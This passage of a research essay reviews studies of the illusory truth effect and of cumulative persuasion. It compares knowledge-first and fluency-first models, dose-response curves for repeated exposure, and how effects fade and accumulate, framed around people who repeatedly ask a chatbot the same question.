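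The disagreement between the 2018 and 2022 results is therefore smaller than it looks. Pennycook and colleagues found no effect after one exposure using a coarse measure, while Lacassagne and colleagues found a tiny effect after five exposures using a fine one. Because the 2022 study changed both the measure and the number of exposures, nobody can say which change made the difference.

### Two models of a true-or-false answer

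Absurd claims are rare in ordinary conversation. What matters more is how people handle a claim that is wrong but not ridiculous, when they have the relevant fact somewhere in memory. The two models in the 2015 study give different answers. Both describe a decision with three ingredients:

- K is the probability that the person retrieves the relevant knowledge, which always leads to the right answer.
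- F is the probability that the person goes by fluency, which always leads to the answer "true".
- G is the probability that someone who has neither to go on guesses "true".

The models differ only in the order of the steps. In the *knowledge-first* model (Fazio and colleagues call it knowledge-conditional), people search their memory and use fluency only if the search fails. In the *fluency-first* model (fluency-conditional), people answer "true" without searching if the sentence is easy enough to process, and search their memory only if it isn't.

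Suppose most people know that a statement is false (K = 0.9) and that guesses are even (G = 0.5). Suppose also that fluency has no effect when the statement is new (F = 0), and that repetition raises F to 0.1.

- For a new statement, both models give the wrong answer "true" with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. The person has to fail to retrieve the fact and then guess wrong.
- After repetition, the fluency-first model gives 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 14.5%. One person in ten says "true" straight away, and the others mostly remember the fact.
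- After repetition, the knowledge-first model gives 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 5.5%. Fluency gets its chance only with the one person in ten who can't retrieve the fact.

So the same boost nearly triples the error rate in one model and hardly changes it in the other. For other kinds of statement, the models agree:

| Type of statement | "True" when new | "True" when repeated, fluency first | "True" when repeated, knowledge first |
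|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known falsehood | 5% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| Well-known truth | 95% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Statement nobody knows about | 50% | 55% | 55% |

To tell the models apart, an experiment needs statements that people know very well are false, and the 2015 study may not have had enough of them. Well-known truths don't help because fluency and knowledge both lead people to answer "true", and their ratings have little room to rise. Statements nobody knows about don't help either, because there is no knowledge for fluency to override.

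The models also differ in their predictions about accuracy. In the example, when statements are new, people answer "true" to 95% of well-known truths and 5% of well-known falsehoods, a gap of 90 percentage points. Under the knowledge-first model, repetition makes people answer "true" slightly more often but leaves the gap at 90 points. Under the fluency-first model, repetition reduces the gap to 81 points, because people become worse at telling truth from falsehood.

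### Why the older data don't settle it

The knowledge-first model lost the 2015 comparison, but two later teams found a technical flaw in its original version. In that version, once the memory search has failed, fluency (F) and a lucky guess (G) produce the same answers. A high F with a low G therefore fits the data as well as a low F with a high G, and researchers can't estimate either one. The flaw is fairly easy to fix, for example by setting F to zero for new statements.

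A more important problem is that both models used a single value of K for truths and falsehoods. Shechter and Klauer argue that retrieving knowledge is easier for truths, because a true sentence resembles the stored fact and so brings it to mind. A false sentence resembles the fact less, and the reader must also notice that the two conflict.

When Schmidt and Heck refitted the 2015 data with separate values for known truths and known falsehoods, the knowledge-first model fitted well. Participants retrieved the relevant knowledge for an estimated 68% of the known truths but only 26% of the known falsehoods. The second figure is very imprecise (the interval runs from 5% to 48%). If it is roughly right, participants mostly failed to recall what they knew when they read a false sentence, so fluency didn't have to override that knowledge.

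Shechter and Klauer then compared refined versions of both models on seven data sets from six papers, and neither was clearly better. One set, which included children, favoured the fluency-first model. Another favoured the knowledge-first model, and it came from the 2019 experiment that Fazio, Rand and Pennycook had used to argue that repetition works equally on every claim.

### The 2025 test

Shechter and Klauer ran two experiments to get a clearer answer. The first used true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible falsehoods, with the three versions differing by as few words as possible. The 198 participants rated how interesting 60 of the statements were, then judged 120 as true or false.

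Repetition made all three kinds of statement seem truer, with an effect of d = 0.367 for truths, 0.246 for plausible falsehoods and 0.165 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted the answers well, with a misfit score of 0.5, where a score above about 3.8 would have counted against it. The fluency-first model fitted badly, scoring 30.0 against a limit of about 6.0. Shechter and Klauer then tried a more flexible fluency-first model, which allowed for the possibility that implausible sentences are hard to read and gain less ease from repetition, but that model also fitted badly.

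The behavioural results are less clear-cut than these scores. The effect for implausible falsehoods was smaller but still present, and its interval (0.02 to 0.31) overlaps heavily with the one for plausible falsehoods (0.10 to 0.39). Much of the difference between the three kinds of statement comes from the large effect for truths.

The second experiment varied how easily knowledge came to mind. Before each statement, 126 students in Freiburg read either a helpful cue or an irrelevant one. The helpful cue for "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine" was that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. If people consult their knowledge first, repetition should have less effect after a helpful cue.

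The cues made people far better at telling truths from falsehoods, but they did not reduce the effect of repetition. Shechter and Klauer nevertheless count the experiment as support for the knowledge-first model, because it fitted the data better than the fluency-first model did. Both models failed by the usual standard, though. The knowledge-first model had a misfit score of 13.1 against a limit of about 6.0, and the fluency-first model had a score of 47.1 against a limit of 7.8.

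As the table above shows, the fluency-first model predicts that repetition will raise "true" answers much more for well-known falsehoods than for well-known truths. In Freiburg, the effect was instead larger for truths (d = 0.50) than for falsehoods (d = 0.14, not clearly different from zero). Neither model predicts this, and the fluency-first model does worse mainly because it more strongly predicts the opposite. Referential theory would do better here, since a true sentence fits with what people already know and repetition should strengthen that fit. Shechter and Klauer link their first experiment to this theory, but they didn't build a model of it.

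### A conflicting result one month later

In January 2026, Schmidt and Heck published three experiments that suggest the opposite. A total of 618 German speakers judged known and unknown trivia statements. The experimenters told some participants that most of the statements were true and others that most were false. In the third experiment, they told one group that 75% were true and the other that 25% were, and offered a bonus for correct answers of up to one and a half times the basic fee.

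Here, known falsehoods did gain more than known truths in five of the six groups. Among people in the third experiment who thought most statements were true, the share of "true" answers rose from 29% to 44% for known falsehoods and from 81% to 87% for known truths. These people had money at stake and mostly had the relevant knowledge. The 15-point rise for known falsehoods looks much more like the fluency-first column of the table.

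When Schmidt and Heck compared the models on everyone's pooled answers, the fluency-first model did best in all three experiments. When they modelled people individually, the refined knowledge-first model did best in the first two and the fluency-first model in the third. They cautiously favour the fluency-first model, but conclude that nobody can yet reject the refined knowledge-first model.

The two papers may have reached different results because of how well people knew the facts. Schmidt and Heck chose "known" statements that about 89% of people had judged correctly in earlier research. But even among participants who thought most statements were false, 19% called a known falsehood true on first reading. Shechter and Klauer looked for falsehoods that leave less room for doubt. Knowledge might override repetition when it is immediate and certain, but sometimes fail to when a person has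 to search their memory for it. That would reconcile most of the findings, but not the Freiburg result, where helpful cues made the answers much clearer without weakening the effect.

Schmidt and Heck also found a reason to doubt the label "fluency". In their third experiment, the estimate of F for repeated statements was 0.26 among people who thought most statements were true and 0.08 among those who thought most were false. Telling people how many statements are true shouldn't change how easily they read a sentence, but it could well change how they interpret that ease, or the feeling that they have seen the sentence before.

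If that is right, repetition may be more powerful when people expect to hear the truth, and someone who thinks a chatbot is usually right is in much the same position as the 75% group. But when Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2018) gave people advice on each statement from an adviser described as anywhere from 50% to 100% accurate, repetition increased belief by the same amount at every level of accuracy. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because one varied the reliability of a list and the other varied the reliability of an adviser. Neither involved a source that people had come to trust through use.

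At first, the person asking about magnesium doesn't know the answer, so K is close to zero and both models predict the full effect of repetition. Their predictions differ once the person learns something relevant, say from a doctor who explains that the evidence for magnesium is weak. If knowledge comes first, the doctor's explanation protects them whenever they remember it, but if fluency comes first, they will sometimes believe the familiar claim even when they could have remembered the explanation. Under either model, remembering is the hard part, and a fluent answer saying magnesium probably helps does little to remind them that the doctor said it probably doesn't.

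## How much does each further repetition add?

The average effect of 0.37 comes from statements repeated only once. To measure what a twentieth encounter adds, researchers need a dose-response curve, which shows how the total effect grows with the number of exposures. The curve might be a straight line or go flat after the first repetition. When Hassan and Barber reviewed the literature in 2021, they knew of only four earlier studies with more than three repetitions, and those studies disagreed.

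### Up to 27 showings in about an hour

The average of 4.49 for repeated statements in Hassan and Barber's first experiment combines several numbers of showings. Each of the 51 participants saw ten statements once, ten three times, and so on up to nine times, which made 250 showings in about 55 minutes. The second experiment had 57 participants, went up to 27 showings and took a little over an hour. These were the average truth ratings a week later, on the six-point scale, with a fitted curve in the last column:

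| Earlier showings | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Logarithmic curve for experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 | 3.84 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 4.51 | | |
| 5 | 4.49 | | |
| 7 | 4.49 | | |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 | 4.60 |
| 18 | | 4.72 | 4.82 |
| 27 | | 4.87 | 4.95 |

In the second experiment, one showing raised the average rating from 3.64 to 4.26, a gain of 0.62 points on a scale that spans five points. Twenty-seven showings raised it to 4.87, so the last 26 together added 0.61 points, about as much as the first alone.

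Hassan and Barber describe this pattern as logarithmic. As a formula:

rating = a + b × log₂(n + 1)

Here n is the number of earlier showings, a is the rating of a new statement, and b is the gain each time n + 1 doubles. Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero and also counts the encounter in the test phase. The rating rises by b when n goes from 0 to 1, from 1 to 3, from 3 to 7, or from 7 to 15, even though the first step takes one extra showing and the last takes eight.

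To test this, Hassan and Barber correlated each participant's truth ratings with the number of showings and with its logarithm. The average correlations were 0.46 for the number and 0.52 for the logarithm in the first experiment, and 0.47 and 0.56 in the second. The correlation with the logarithm was reliably higher in both experiments.

The gains shrink with repetition, but fitting better than a straight line is a weak test of the logarithmic formula, and the averages seem to level off faster than the formula allows. Fitting it to the five averages from the second experiment gives a = 3.84 and b = 0.23, and the last column of the table shows the resulting predictions. They are too low after one showing and too high after 18 and 27. The predicted gain between 9 and 27 showings is 0.34 points, but the actual gain was 0.09. None of the differences between 9, 18 and 27 showings was statistically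 significant.

The effect may level off completely. Suppose the first showing adds 0.62 points and each later showing adds half as much as the one before. The total then never exceeds 1.24 points, and nearly reaches that by the ninth showing. This curve matches the five averages somewhat better than the logarithm does, but that is weak evidence because it was chosen after looking at them. It also fits the reasoning behind the experiment, since Hassan and Barber expected diminishing gains because nerve cells respond exponentially less to a stimulus as it repeats. Gains that shrink exponentially add up to a fixed limit, unlike a logarithm, which keeps rising forever.

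With samples this small, the two curves are hard to tell apart up to 27 showings, but they diverge after that. Between 27 and 100 showings, the logarithmic curve rises another 0.43 points, while the levelling curve barely rises. Hassan and Barber doubt that repetitions beyond the ninth have much practical value.

Some of the flattening may come from the rating scale. After 27 showings, the average rating was 4.87 and the standard deviation was about 1, so many participants must have been close to the maximum of 6. Their ratings had little room to rise, even if the statements kept becoming more plausible to them.

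There are other reasons for caution. About 150 people agreed to take part in each experiment, but little more than a third of them finished both sessions and passed the attention checks. All the statements were true, and nobody was trying to persuade the participants. They spent about an hour reading isolated sentences, and Hassan and Barber suspect that boredom may have increased the effect, since careless reading seems to strengthen it. Most importantly for repeated consultation, a statement shown 27 times came up every two and a half minutes on average, whereas someone might ask a chatbot about magnesium only every few days.

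### Did earlier studies find a plateau?

Arkes, Boehm and Xu (1991) concluded that only the first repetition matters. In one of their experiments, people judged the truth of statements in six sessions. Ratings rose from the first session to the second, but no later session differed significantly from the one before it.

That is weak evidence for a plateau. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, neighbouring conditions rarely differed significantly either, yet ratings were clearly higher after nine showings than after one. Several increases can each be too small to detect but add up to a detectable one.

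In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel (2022) suggest another explanation for the plateau: people in the 1991 study judged truth in every session. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.10 when people judged truth at the first encounter, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task. If this explains the plateau, repetition might affect chatbot users less than it affects people idly rating trivia, because someone who asks a chatbot whether magnesium works presumably thinks about whether the answer is true.

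However, the 1991 sessions were a week apart, and Ye and colleagues note that the benefit of judging truth early seems to disappear after about two days. In the 1977 study, ratings of repeated statements rose from session to session even though the students judged truth every time. The plateau more likely appeared because the 1991 comparisons were too weak to detect small gains.

Two other studies found that perceived truth kept rising with repetition, but by smaller and smaller amounts. According to Hassan and Barber, Hawkins and colleagues (2001) found this for up to four repetitions, and DiFonzo and colleagues (2016) for up to nine. The 2016 study presented rumours as part of a story and used only one statement for each number of repetitions, so one unusually believable rumour could have distorted the curve.

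### Fifteen days of text messages

The experiment by Fazio and colleagues is the closest match to repeated consultation. They recruited Americans online and sent them five text messages a day for 15 days. Each message contained a trivia statement, such as the false "Lima is the capital of Chile", and asked how interesting it was. On day 16, the researchers asked participants to rate the truth of 18 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true).

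The analysis covers 435 people and ten of the statements. In the final survey, two of the ten were new to each participant. Participants were seeing the other eight for the second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth time, counting the survey itself. Fazio and colleagues rotated the statements between groups, as Hassan and Barber did.

Each doubling of the number of views raised the average rating by about 0.25 points, for true and false statements alike. After 16 views, a statement was therefore about one point above a new one. This takes an average statement from just below "possibly true" to just below "probably true". (Fazio and colleagues describe 0.25 as the gain per unit of natural logarithm, which would make the total 0.7 points. But in the coding they list, one unit is one doubling.)

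The result is very close to Hassan and Barber's. Fitting the same formula to their averages gives a gain of 0.24 points per doubling in the first experiment and 0.23 in the second. This agreement is encouraging because one team spread the repetitions over two weeks and tested people straight afterwards, while the other fitted them into an hour and tested people a week later.

If a claim about magnesium behaved like these trivia statements, one earlier answer would raise its rating by 0.25 points and twenty would raise it by 0.25 × log₂(21) ≈ 1.1 points, a little over four times as much. The twentieth answer would add about 0.02 points. The ratio may be even smaller, because the first showing had such a large effect in Hassan and Barber's raw averages. In their second experiment, one showing raised ratings by 0.62 points and 18 showings raised them by 1.08, a ratio of 1.7.

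Twenty exposures to a claim seem to have between two and four times the effect of one, at least for trivia. That is far less than twenty times the effect, but a test that exposes people to a claim only once would still miss at least half the effect of twenty exposures.

The experiment still differs from repeated consultation in several ways. Participants didn't ask for the messages, which gave no reasons and concerned bland facts such as the name of Pinocchio's goldfish. The experimenters had also told participants that some of the statements were false. The analysis included only ten statements, so it's hard to know how far the exact slope would apply to other claims.

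### Does spacing matter?

Fazio and colleagues also compared two schedules. Among the statements with two, four or eight views, half appeared on consecutive days just before the survey, and the other half at equal intervals of two, four or eight days. Ratings for the widely spaced statements were 0.08 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Spacing may still matter, because the statements shown on consecutive days were also the more recent ones. Wider spacing might strengthen each repetition while the longer delay weakens it, leaving no visible difference. Hassan and Barber expected wider spacing to help, since the brain's response to a repeated stimulus falls off less when the repetitions are spread out, and they report that preliminary results from their laboratory agreed. Even the tighter schedule in the text-message study had only one showing a day,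 so the study compares frequent use with less frequent use and can't show what would happen if someone asked a chatbot the same question ten times in an evening.

### Why the curve bends

Fazio and colleagues built a computer model to see whether the usual explanations of the illusory truth effect would produce a curve like theirs. It works as follows:

1. Each encounter with a statement leaves an incomplete copy in memory, with about 60% of its features intact.
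2. When the statement comes up again, the model compares it with everything in memory. The more copies resemble it, and the more closely they do, the more familiar it is.
3. The truth rating rises if the statement is more familiar than those the person has rated so far, and falls if it is less familiar.

In this version of the model, the tenth copy adds about as much familiarity as the second, so the model doesn't reproduce the shrinking effect of later repetitions. The researchers then changed one assumption, so that people stored a statement less accurately if it was already more familiar. The new version fitted the ratings far better. They suggest that people pay less attention to something they have already read, but stress that other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

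If later repetitions add less because people stop paying attention, the drop might be smaller for someone using a chatbot. People usually read an answer they have just asked for, and the chatbot rarely words it in exactly the same way twice, so the fifteenth answer about magnesium may get more attention than a fifteenth text about Pinocchio's goldfish. Neither Hassan and Barber nor Fazio and colleagues tested this.

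### Beyond trivia and beyond the average

In a second text-message experiment, Pillai and colleagues (2023) repeatedly sent 607 Americans news headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, over 15 days. Afterwards, the repeated headlines seemed truer to participants than new ones, but the wrongdoing they described seemed less unethical, and more repetitions generally made people more lenient. Many spaced repetitions can therefore affect moral judgments as well as belief, and can do so with news as well as trivia. Someone who repeats a scandal to stir up outrage may end up reducing that outrage.

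All these curves are averages, and individuals vary a lot. In Hassan and Barber's second experiment, the correlation between a participant's ratings and the logarithm of the number of showings ranged from −0.82 to 0.99. With only five points per person, much of that range must be noise. But De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues found substantial differences between people that behaved like a stable trait in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* (2025), which used 108,600 truth judgments from 543 people in five sessions over 33 days. If some people respond strongly to repetition every time, the average curve underestimates how much their beliefs will change over months of AI use.

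### When repetition looks like persuasion

Koch and Zerback (2013) studied a case in which, unlike in the trivia experiments, someone had something to gain from being believed. According to Hassan and Barber, participants read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system, in which the claim that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations appeared one, three, five or seven times.

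Repetition had two opposing effects. It made the claim more believable, but it also made participants more likely to think that the founder was trying to persuade them, which lowered their trust in the founder and their belief in the claim. Psychologists call this resistance "reactance". The experiment varied only the number of repetitions, not how suspicious people were, so the evidence for two separate effects comes from a statistical model of participants' answers. Also, almost all readers would notice the same claim seven times in one interview.

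Advertising researchers have long reported something similar. Koch (2017), in *Again and again (and again)*, reviews studies of repeated exposure and finds that attitudes may improve, change no further, get worse, get worse and then better, or get better and then worse. The last pattern is the most common for persuasive messages.

Psychologists have usually explained the rise and fall as the result of two opposing processes. Berlyne (1970) proposed that people first get used to a new stimulus and like it more, then grow tired of it. Cacioppo and Petty (1979) studied what people think as a message is repeated. *Repeated Messages*, a summary of their experiments, reports that negative thoughts became less common with moderate repetition, as people took in the arguments, and more common again with heavy repetition.

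In the experiments covered by *Advertising Repetition* (2015), a meta-analysis by Schmidt and Eisend, attitudes were most favourable after about ten exposures to an advertisement. Hassan and Barber note that attitudes declined after that. Recall rose steadily and didn't level off before the eighth exposure.

The figure of ten applies to attitudes, not to whether people think a claim is true, so it isn't a general limit. Hassan and Barber found no decline in truth ratings even after 27 showings. Liking for neutral stimuli with no persuasive message peaks much later, at around 62 exposures according to a meta-analysis they cite. Koch also argues that the number of exposures means little unless the intervals between them are known. A product that appears on screen several times in a minute makes a different impression from one that appears now and then throughout a film.

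*How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time* (2024), a more recent longitudinal experiment, found that persuasive messages made people think more about the content and resist it more than control messages did, but had no detectable effect on attitudes or fatigue. Only anger changed with further exposures, rising steadily. Evidently, repeated persuasion can have no growing effect on attitudes even when people aren't tired of it.

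Repetition can also make people trust the source more. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports this effect in four preregistered experiments. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, repetition made statements seem truer whether or not people were seeing a lot of advertising. People may therefore need a more specific reason to become suspicious, such as a speaker with an obvious interest in the claim.

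Someone who asks a chatbot about magnesium twenty times and gets the same answer each time has little reason to think the chatbot is trying to sell them magnesium. They might become suspicious if it also recommended magnesium when they asked about something unrelated, such as a tax form.

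## Do persuasive effects build up faster than they fade?

If someone asks about magnesium every three days, the effect of each answer will have partly faded before they read the next. The dose-response curves mostly don't account for this fading. Fazio and colleagues tested people straight after the last text message, and Hassan and Barber presented all their repetitions within about an hour. Over months of use, the total effect depends on how much each answer adds and how much fades between answers.

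### How quickly the truth effect fades

The most direct evidence comes from the month-long study in which Henderson and colleagues tested the same people four times. Participants first sorted 64 obscure trivia statements by topic. They then rated 16 of these statements at once, 16 others a day later, 16 after a week and the last 16 after a month, each time mixed with 16 new ones. Everyone therefore rated each repeated statement after exactly one earlier reading, and the early tests couldn't refresh the effect for the later ones. These are the average truth ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, based on 567 people:

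| Time since first reading | Repeated | New | Difference | Share of the immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 100% |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 57% |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 40% |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 21% |

The last column shows retention, the share of an immediate effect that remains at a later date. Ratings of new statements hardly changed, so the effect shrank because ratings of repeated statements fell. It was still statistically reliable after a month, but the share of participants who rated repeated statements higher on average than new ones had fallen from 75% to 61%.

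The effect faded quickly at first and then more slowly. It lost 43% on the first day, but 40% of the original effect was left after a week. If it had kept losing 43% a day, only 2% would have been left. The slowdown matters for accumulation because the simplest formulas assume that the same percentage disappears every day.

All of this applies to a statement someone has read once. The effect may fade more slowly for a claim they have seen twenty times. After a week, Hassan and Barber's participants still rated heavily repeated statements more than a point higher than new ones, but the experiments used only one delay, so they can't show how fast the effect was fading.

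The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues found a less clear pattern. The average effect was 0.46 when the test came immediately, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, they found only one significant difference between delays. The effect was smaller on the same day than later in the week, which is the opposite of what decay would produce. The 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues found no relationship between delay and the size of the effect.

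I would give the single study more weight on this question, if only because it compares the same people on the same pool of statements.

Studies with long delays tend to use different materials and tasks from those with short delays, and only 41 of the 366 estimates involve a delay of more than a week. The two results are also compatible. If 21% to 40% of an immediate effect of 0.46 remained, the average effect would be 0.10 to 0.18, which is within the wide interval for the longest delays (0.06 to 0.44).

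### Adding up effects that fade

Suppose each conversation shifts a person's belief by an amount D, and a share r of the existing shift survives until the next conversation. After the first conversation the total is D. After the second it is D plus the surviving rD, and so on:

total after n conversations = D × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Because r is less than 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the total approaches a ceiling of D / (1 − r). At the ceiling, each conversation adds as much as has faded since the last one.

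For persuasion by AI, a reasonable starting value is 40% retention after a month, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of one conversation remained by then. With exponential decay and a month of 30 days, the ceilings are as follows:

- Monthly conversations: r = 0.40, and the ceiling is 1 / 0.60 ≈ 1.7D.
- Weekly conversations: r = 0.40^(7/30) ≈ 0.81, and the ceiling is about 5.2D.
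- Daily conversations: r = 0.40^(1/30) ≈ 0.97, and the ceiling is about 33D.

In effect, the formula multiplies D by the number of conversations in roughly the past month, which assumes that the thirtieth conversation is as persuasive as the first. At Hackenburg and colleagues' 8.34 points per conversation, the figure for daily use would be a shift of 277 points on a 100-point scale, so it is not a forecast.

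The trivia experiments suggest that later exposures add less to the effect, which either grows roughly logarithmically or levels off completely. In both cases, the effect could also fade over time.

On the levelling curve, belief can shift by at most 2D, and each conversation closes half of the remaining gap. With fading, a shift of x shrinks to rx before the next conversation, which then raises it to rx + (2D − rx)/2 = D + rx/2. The shift stops growing when this equals x, so the ceiling is D / (1 − r/2).

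For the logarithmic curve, suppose that each conversation leaves a memory trace that fades exponentially, and that the shift in belief is D × log₂(1 + the traces that are left). To match 40% retention of a single conversation's effect, a trace has to fade to about 32% in a month. The ceilings then look like this:

| How often | Every conversation adds the same | Logarithmic curve | Levelling curve |
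|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1.7D | 1.3D | 1.3D |
| Weekly | 5.2D | 2.4D | 1.7D |
| Every three days | 11D | 3.4D | 1.8D |
| Daily | 33D | 4.8D | 1.9D |

For daily use, the estimate falls from 33D to between 1.9D and 4.8D, or 16 to 40 points if one conversation is worth 8.34 points. For the magnesium question, asked every three days, the long-run total is about 2 to 3.5 times the effect of one answer. From the trivia curves alone, without fading, twenty answers would have two to four times the effect of one. Fading therefore makes only a moderate difference at this pace, because it leaves room for the next answer to have an effect.

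These are illustrations. The shape of the curve comes from studies of trivia and the retention from studies of political persuasion, and nobody has shown that the two can validly be combined.

Assuming exponential decay can also overstate how much the effects build up. Suppose someone meets a claim every day for a month, each encounter adds the same D, and each effect fades as the trivia ratings did. A smooth curve through the four test results gives a total of about 11D after 31 encounters. An exponential curve with the same 21% left after a month gives about 16D, because it falls too slowly in the first few days.

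Over longer periods, slow late decay has the opposite consequence. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on newspaper opinion pieces by Coppock and colleagues (2018), in which about half of the effect disappeared within ten days and the rest remained after a month. If that remaining half never faded, and every new piece worked as well as the first, each piece would add a permanent D/2 and the total would have no ceiling. Any limit would then have to come from later messages working less well. So the most important thing to know is how much a second message adds when it arrives days after the first, which political scientists have tried to measure.

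### One dose of partisan news or two

In November 2017, Baum and colleagues recruited 7,393 Americans for an online survey in three waves, a week apart. The second wave had 4,926 participants and the third had 4,526. In each of the first two waves, participants read a short article from Fox News against legalizing marijuana, one from MSNBC in favour, or one about grocery shopping. Half chose their article and the other half got one at random. In all three waves, participants answered a set of questions about marijuana policy, which the researchers combined into a single score.

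Compared with the grocery article, one Fox article moved the score by 0.139 in the conservative direction (95% interval 0.004 to 0.274). The effect was about the same a week later, and 0.217 a week after that. The MSNBC article had no clear effect in any wave. The apparent rise in the Fox effect is well within the margin of error, and a single short article is unlikely to grow more persuasive by itself. These participants had also chosen a second article in the meantime, so this part of the study doesn't cleanly measure how one article's effect fades.

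Two later experiments did, because participants got nothing to read or watch in the second wave. The topic was whether to break up large technology companies. People who watched an MSNBC clip wanted to break up 0.485 more companies than people who watched a cookery clip, and 0.229 more a week later, which is 47% retention. The effect of a Fox clip went from 0.307 fewer companies to 0.113 fewer, which is 37% retention, though the second figure could be due to chance. With articles instead of clips, the Fox effect was close to zero after a week, while the MSNBC effect rose from 0.171 to 0.241. Estimates of one-week retention therefore range from about zero to more than 100%. They show that some of the effect can last a week, but they are too noisy to give a value for r.

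Only the marijuana experiment could test accumulation, by comparing people who got the same outlet's article twice with people who got it only in the second wave. Baum and colleagues found no reliable difference. But this is very weak evidence, because the two random assignments produced nine combinations of articles, none with more than 148 people. The interval for the effect of two articles ran from −4.62 to 5.92 times the effect of one for Fox, and from −2.57 to 5.52 times for MSNBC. These intervals are compatible with a second article adding nothing, doubling the effect or reversing it.

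They then calculated how large an experiment would have to be. Suppose the second Fox article works exactly as well as the first, so that two doses have twice the effect of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need:

- 33,083 people with all nine combinations of articles
- 18,379 people with the five combinations that bear on accumulation
- 11,028 people with only three groups, who get Fox twice, Fox once or no Fox at all.

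Even these numbers are optimistic, because Baum and colleagues think the second article probably adds less than the first. The required sample grows with the square of the precision needed, so if the second article added half as much, the three-group version would need about 44,000 people. They conclude that such experiments can't realistically measure accumulation without strong modelling assumptions.

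That conclusion may be too pessimistic for AI. If a conversation moved people twice as far as the Fox article did, the three-group experiment would need a quarter as many people. That would be about 2,800 if the second conversation worked as well as the first, or about 11,000 if it worked half as well. Google DeepMind's manipulation study had 10,101 participants, so a large developer could run an experiment of this size. Comparing one conversation with ten would make the difference easier to detect, although more people would drop out.

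Earlier experiments with two doses had produced conflicting results. According to Baum and colleagues, Levendusky (2013) showed people editorials from their own political side and found that several exposures polarized them more than one did, though the second added less than the first. Lecheler and de Vreese (2013) found that repeated exposure may have no more effect than a single exposure. The conflict isn't surprising, given how many people a reliable comparison seems to need. Either of the shrinking curves would predict Levendusky's result.

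Some people may also have heard the arguments before the experiment, on television for example. Their first exposure in the experiment may be their fiftieth overall, leaving little room for further change. Baum and colleagues call this "pretreatment" and expect the largest effects among people with little previous exposure. Someone who has only vaguely heard of magnesium for sleep would be in that group at first, but not after a few weeks of asking an AI about it.

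### Weeks of a different news diet

Other researchers have spent weeks changing what some people watch or read, and compared them with people who carried on as before. Such experiments measure the total effect of many exposures but can't show how much the later ones added.

In *The consequences of online partisan media* (2021), Guess, Barberá and colleagues studied 1,037 Americans around the 2018 midterm elections. They gave some participants incentives to change their browser's default settings and the accounts they followed on social media, so that they would see more of either left-leaning HuffPost or right-leaning Fox News. Records of about 19 million web visits showed that the change in news use lasted at least eight weeks.

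Yet they found little evidence that weeks of extra partisan news directly changed people's opinions. The increase in exposure may have been small, however, because people could ignore what appeared in their feeds, and Baum and colleagues think this limited the study's ability to detect lasting effects.

Both groups did, however, trust the mainstream media less, up to a year later, and *The consequences of online partisan media* raises the possibility of "subtle, cumulative dynamics". Lower trust in other sources could make a favoured source more persuasive later, even if nobody's opinions have changed yet. But exposure doesn't always change trust in the obvious direction. In *Partisan media effects beyond one-shot experimental designs*, researchers randomly assigned people to different feeds on a news portal for a week. Democrats who saw more news from the other side came to think Fox News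 less unfair, but Republicans' views of MSNBC didn't change in the same way. Republicans who repeatedly saw news from their own side came to think Fox *more* unfair, which the researchers hadn't expected.

Much heavier exposure had a clearer effect on attitudes. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, used television viewing data to find regular Fox News viewers and paid some of them to watch CNN instead for a month (September 2020, according to PolitiFact). According to Columbia Journalism Review (2022), the roughly 800 viewers in the study reported watching about 14 hours of Fox a week. The more than 300 who were paid to watch CNN got $15 an hour, took regular quizzes on what they had seen, and averaged nearly six hours of CNN a week.

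These viewers learned a good deal about the topics CNN covered, and their attitudes on those topics became more moderate. So about 24 hours of viewing over a month can change the attitudes of people who would normally avoid the source. Familiarity probably doesn't explain the change, because the viewers were getting new information all month. Broockman and Kalla chose the two channels partly because partisan outlets on opposite sides tend to report different facts. The study also had no group that watched CNN for just one evening, so we can't tell whether the other weeks mattered.

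### Three exposures in one sitting

The strongest claims for accumulation come from a group led by the psychologist Robert Epstein. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, had 1,488 undecided American voters use a simulation of Google search, X or Amazon's voice assistant Alexa three times. The content favoured one of two candidates, and participants said after each round whom they would vote for. Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2025), in *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, then had 536 people use all three simulations in random order. Except in a control group, each person saw the same bias on all three.

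The main measure is the percentage increase in the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate. If 100 out of 200 people supported the candidate beforehand and 142 did afterwards, the increase is 42%.

| Experiment | After one exposure | After two | After three | Added by each exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 14.3% | 20.2% | 22.6% | 14.3, 5.9, 2.4 |
| X | 49.7% | 61.8% | 69.1% | 49.7, 12.1, 7.3 |
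| Alexa | 72.1% | 91.2% | 98.6% | 72.1, 19.1, 7.4 |
| All three platforms | 42.4% | 56.5% | 66.7% | 42.4, 14.1, 10.2 |

In every experiment, each exposure added less than the one before, and the second added between about a quarter and two fifths as much as the first. Epstein and his co-authors call these effects additive, which is true only in the sense that the total keeps rising.

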